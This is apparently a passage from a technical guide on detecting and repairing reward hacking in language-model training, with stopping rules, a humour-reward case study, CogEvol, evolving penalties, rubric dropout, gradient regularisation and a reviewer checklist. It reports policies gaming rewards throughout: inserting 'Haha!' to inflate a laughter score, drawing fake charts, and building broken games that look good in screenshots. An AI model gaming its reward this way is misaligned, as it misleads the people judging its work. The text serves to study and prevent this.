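| Mean and spread of each feature, before clipping | a mean is more than 2 reference standard deviations from the reference mean |
| Pass rate of each gate | it is below its starting value after 50 updates |
| Variety across prompts | an uncommon word appears in over 10% of stories and three times as often as at the start |
| Gold measure on prompts kept out of training | two readings in a row are clearly below the best so far |

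In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a policy trained on a learned reward for creative writing used the word "galactic" in almost all its stories, whatever the prompt. Counting words across prompts would have revealed this loss of variety.

The gold measure shouldn't share code or features with the reward, or it may have the same loopholes. It can be slow and expensive because it runs only occasionally. In *Rubric Dropout*, outputs were graded every 20 steps by a strong language model that cost about 20 times as much as the model supplying the training reward. For stories, the designer could have people compare 100 new outputs with outputs from the starting model.

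It is best to write the stopping rules before the run, because people may be reluctant to stop once the reward is rising. The rules should also allow for noise. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts this to about 2%. When a rule triggers, someone should read the highest-scoring recent outputs before deciding whether to go back to an earlier version of the model.

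### *Comedic Fool's Gold*: testing a reward for humour

Larson tested a reward for conversational humour in much the same way, recording targets and alarm thresholds before each run. The policy and a second model talked through an office task, such as sorting a supply closet, and the second model sometimes joked, teased or complained. The policy had no instruction to be funny.

Larson first tried a gate for surprise. A model predicted an ordinary reply and a reply with a twist. To pass, the actual reply had to differ from the ordinary prediction and be closer to the one with the twist, as measured by embeddings. The gate passed 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies with their words shuffled. A fluency filter separated real from shuffled text perfectly in this sample, but the combined gate rejected some witty replies and failed further checks. Larson used neither version in training.

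The reward that Larson did use came from an audience model that continued the conversation. The score was the natural logarithm of the probability that the next message would begin with laughter. Adding "Haha!" to the policy's reply made it no wittier but raised the score by an average of 6.36 nats, which makes laughter about 580 times as likely.

Larson first removed laughter from the policy's messages in the copy that the audience model read. The partner's laughter still raised the policy's score, so the final filter removed laughter from both speakers' messages. Eight common forms, such as "lol" and "hahaha", then had almost no effect, but three emoji and "xD" still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats, and "(laughs)" added about 2. The policy hardly ever used the unfiltered emoji or "xD", so they don't explain the results below, but it might learn to use them in a longer run.

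Training used a weighted sum of scores for staying on topic, avoiding repetition and predicted laughter, with a penalty for format errors. Evaluation multiplied similar parts:

C = F × (1 − S) × (1 + 0.5T) × B

F is the share of replies on topic, S is the worst self-repetition, and T is predicted laughter on a scale from 0 to 1. B is 1 if every reply passes the format checks and 0 otherwise. In the last two runs, one badly formatted reply in a ten-reply conversation lowered the training reward by about 0.05 but reduced the evaluation score to zero.

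Each of the three runs lasted 200 GRPO steps and started from the previous run's model. The gains are relative to the original model.

| Run | Gain in C | Target | Gain in T | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0593 | 0.03 | almost none | not set |
| 2, laughter weight raised from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.0257 | 0.03 | 0.0032 | 0.015 |
| 3, more trainable parameters and the final filter | 0.0903 | 0.02 | 0.0092 | 0.015 |

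About two-thirds of the gain in the first run came from fewer conversations scoring zero. The third run's averages imply a similar split. Zero scores fell from 184 to 110 per 1,000 conversations, which accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.0903 gain.

Humour contributed very little to the composite. The formula multiplies T by 0.5, so the third run's gain in T raised C by only about 0.003, and even reaching the humour target would have added only about 0.005. The composite could therefore easily pass its target without the model becoming any funnier. Two repeat evaluations of the third model gave gains in T of 0.0148 and 0.0086, both still short of the humour target.

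No outside raters judged the replies. According to Larson's records, one author reviewed selected pairs and favoured the audience model over a scorer trained on ratings of cartoon captions. In the pairs where the author recorded no preference, neither reply was funny. The results show that training produced fewer conversations with serious faults, but not whether people would find the model more amusing.

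### Changing the rules and retraining

Once a policy has exploited a reward, the designer can repair the reward or change how training uses it. Only some of these fixes have been tested on rewards with coded parts.

| Repair | Rewards used in the tests |
|---|---|
| Change the rules and retrain | Coded rules combined with a model's ratings |
| Add penalties during training | Learned reward models only |
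| Drop criteria at random | Criteria graded by a language model only |
| Gradient regularisation | Learned reward models, a language-model judge and coded checks of mathematics answers |

*CogEvol* (2026) describes models that make slides and interactive web pages for lessons. Coded rules supply 40% of the slide reward and check for faults such as overlapping elements and overflowing tables. A model that looks at the finished slide supplies the other 60%. The rules went through five versions, each fixing something the policy had learned to exploit. The policy once avoided the rules for charts by drawing fake charts out of styled text, so the team added a penalty for fake charts.

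They also found a bug in the coordinate conversion code that had weakened the rules. In early training rounds, content improved while layout got worse, and at the worst point 45% of slides had severely broken layouts. After the repair, content and layout improved together. The paper doesn't test the effect of the fake-chart penalty separately.

Whenever the reward changed, the team rescored all the earlier models with the new version. A stricter reward for web pages lowered scores by about 25 points, so comparing new scores with old ones would have made every model seem to get worse.

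The web-page reward had a more serious fault. It judged only screenshots, so the policy learned to make games that looked good but didn't work. The team added a program that operates the controls in a browser, and a hard gate for pages that don't respond. They retrained a 4-billion-parameter model from the same starting point on the same data. Its game score had fallen by 12.1 points under the old reward, but rose by 5.8 under the new one. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the final game score was 18.8 under the old reward and 57.6 under the new one.

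Those scores come from the repaired reward itself, so independent checks matter more. Their results are mixed. When the team tested pages by hand, 6 of 24 were unusable before the repair and 3 of 30 afterwards. Chance could explain the difference, and the prompts were not identical. On an outside test with 127 topics, the old reward produced a slightly higher page-structure score (57.96 against 57.50), but the new one produced more pages without browser errors (123 against 116).

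### Adding penalties during training

*Evolving Penalties* repairs the reward without restarting the run. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs and looks for suspicious patterns among those with positive advantages. It can propose one new penalty at a time, for a pattern that appears in outputs for at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every output, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the learned reward. The system drops a penalty when the policy stops triggering it.

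| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, late in training | Story writing, best | Story writing, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

These scores come from outside benchmarks judged by language models. For counselling, the model that proposed the penalties was also the main judge, but scores from a different judge showed a similar gap late in training (3.59 against 4.05).

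The method corrects a habit only after it has appeared. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose just as it did without penalties until the team added a penalty for that opening. Retraining the reward model did not replace the penalties. The team added about 15,000 comparisons in which the worse reply showed one of the known patterns, but the policy then exploited mostly different ones.

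All these tests used learned reward models. If the reward is a formula, a person or language model could look for patterns in the same way and then write code to penalise them. The designer should keep logging the original formula's score, because each added penalty changes what the total measures.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random share of the grading criteria at each step. It must grade all outputs for one prompt on the same criteria, because GRPO compares their scores with each other. The table gives the gold judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model. "Later" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

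| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, later | Science, best | Science, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. On the medical task, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Each row comes from a single run.

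The paper's derivation helps explain why the benefit is partial. Suppose training drops each criterion half the time. An exploit worth 1 point on one criterion then earns 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An improvement worth 0.25 on each of four criteria also earns 0.5 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.25. The policy may learn the exploit more slowly because its signal is noisier, but the exploit's average reward is the same as the improvement's.

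All the tests used criteria graded by a language model and always kept at least three of them, so a story reward with only three features would have nothing to drop. In a longer formula, the structural gates should stay on at every step, because switching one off would remove the penalty for breaking its rule.

### Favouring flat optima

Gradient regularisation leaves the reward alone and changes the training objective. The gradient measures how strongly the average reward responds to small changes in the model's parameters. Ackermann and colleagues subtract a multiple of its squared length:

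average reward − γ × ‖gradient‖²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. They argue that exploits often lie on sharp peaks, where a small change to the model greatly changes the reward. The penalty steers training towards flatter regions, where they expect the reward to be more accurate. It requires calculating the gradient twice, but in their training runs on mathematics this added about 0.09 seconds to a step that took more than 7 seconds.

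The coded reward in their tests was the closest to a composite formula. It gave credit for a correct mathematics answer and for the required format. The table shows accuracy on new problems, with parameter counts in billions.

| Training | Coded reward, 0.5 | Coded reward, 1.5 | Model judge, 0.5 | Model judge, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
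| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the coded reward, the unregularised policy over-optimised format, the easier goal. Regularisation improved accuracy but made formatting slightly worse.

In one run with a model judge, the gradient grew as hacking began, so its size is worth logging. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method may also favour a region that is flat and wrong. Clipping in a reward formula can create such a region beyond the clipping limit, where the gradient can stay small even as the stories get worse.

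### Reviewing another team's reward

A reviewer needs the code, the rated examples and the training logs. The following questions cover the faults most likely to matter:

1. Does the code match the written formula? Recalculate the reward for a few outputs by hand.
2. Can the score be negative before a gate multiplies it? If so, breaking a rule may raise the reward.
3. Did the team measure each feature's correlation with ratings within prompts, on the model's own outputs and on fresh data?
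4. Where do the means and standard deviations come from, and do they change during training?
5. How do blank, shuffled, padded and copied outputs score?
6. What does the highest-scoring text for each feature look like?
7. Do people still prefer the best-of-n winners as n increases?
8. How often does the starting model pass each gate, and how many groups contain no passing output?
9. Does the evaluation use the real prompts? A bug in *CogEvol*'s early tests left out the topic, which made a gain of 4.8 points look like 11.6.
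10. Could the evaluation share a loophole with the reward?
11. How much of any gain comes from fewer zero scores, and how much from the quality the team wanted to improve?
12. Did the team set its targets and stopping rules before training?
13. After each change to the reward, did the team rescore earlier models, known exploits and good outputs?
14. Has anyone read the final model's outputs for many prompts side by side, including both random and high-scoring ones?
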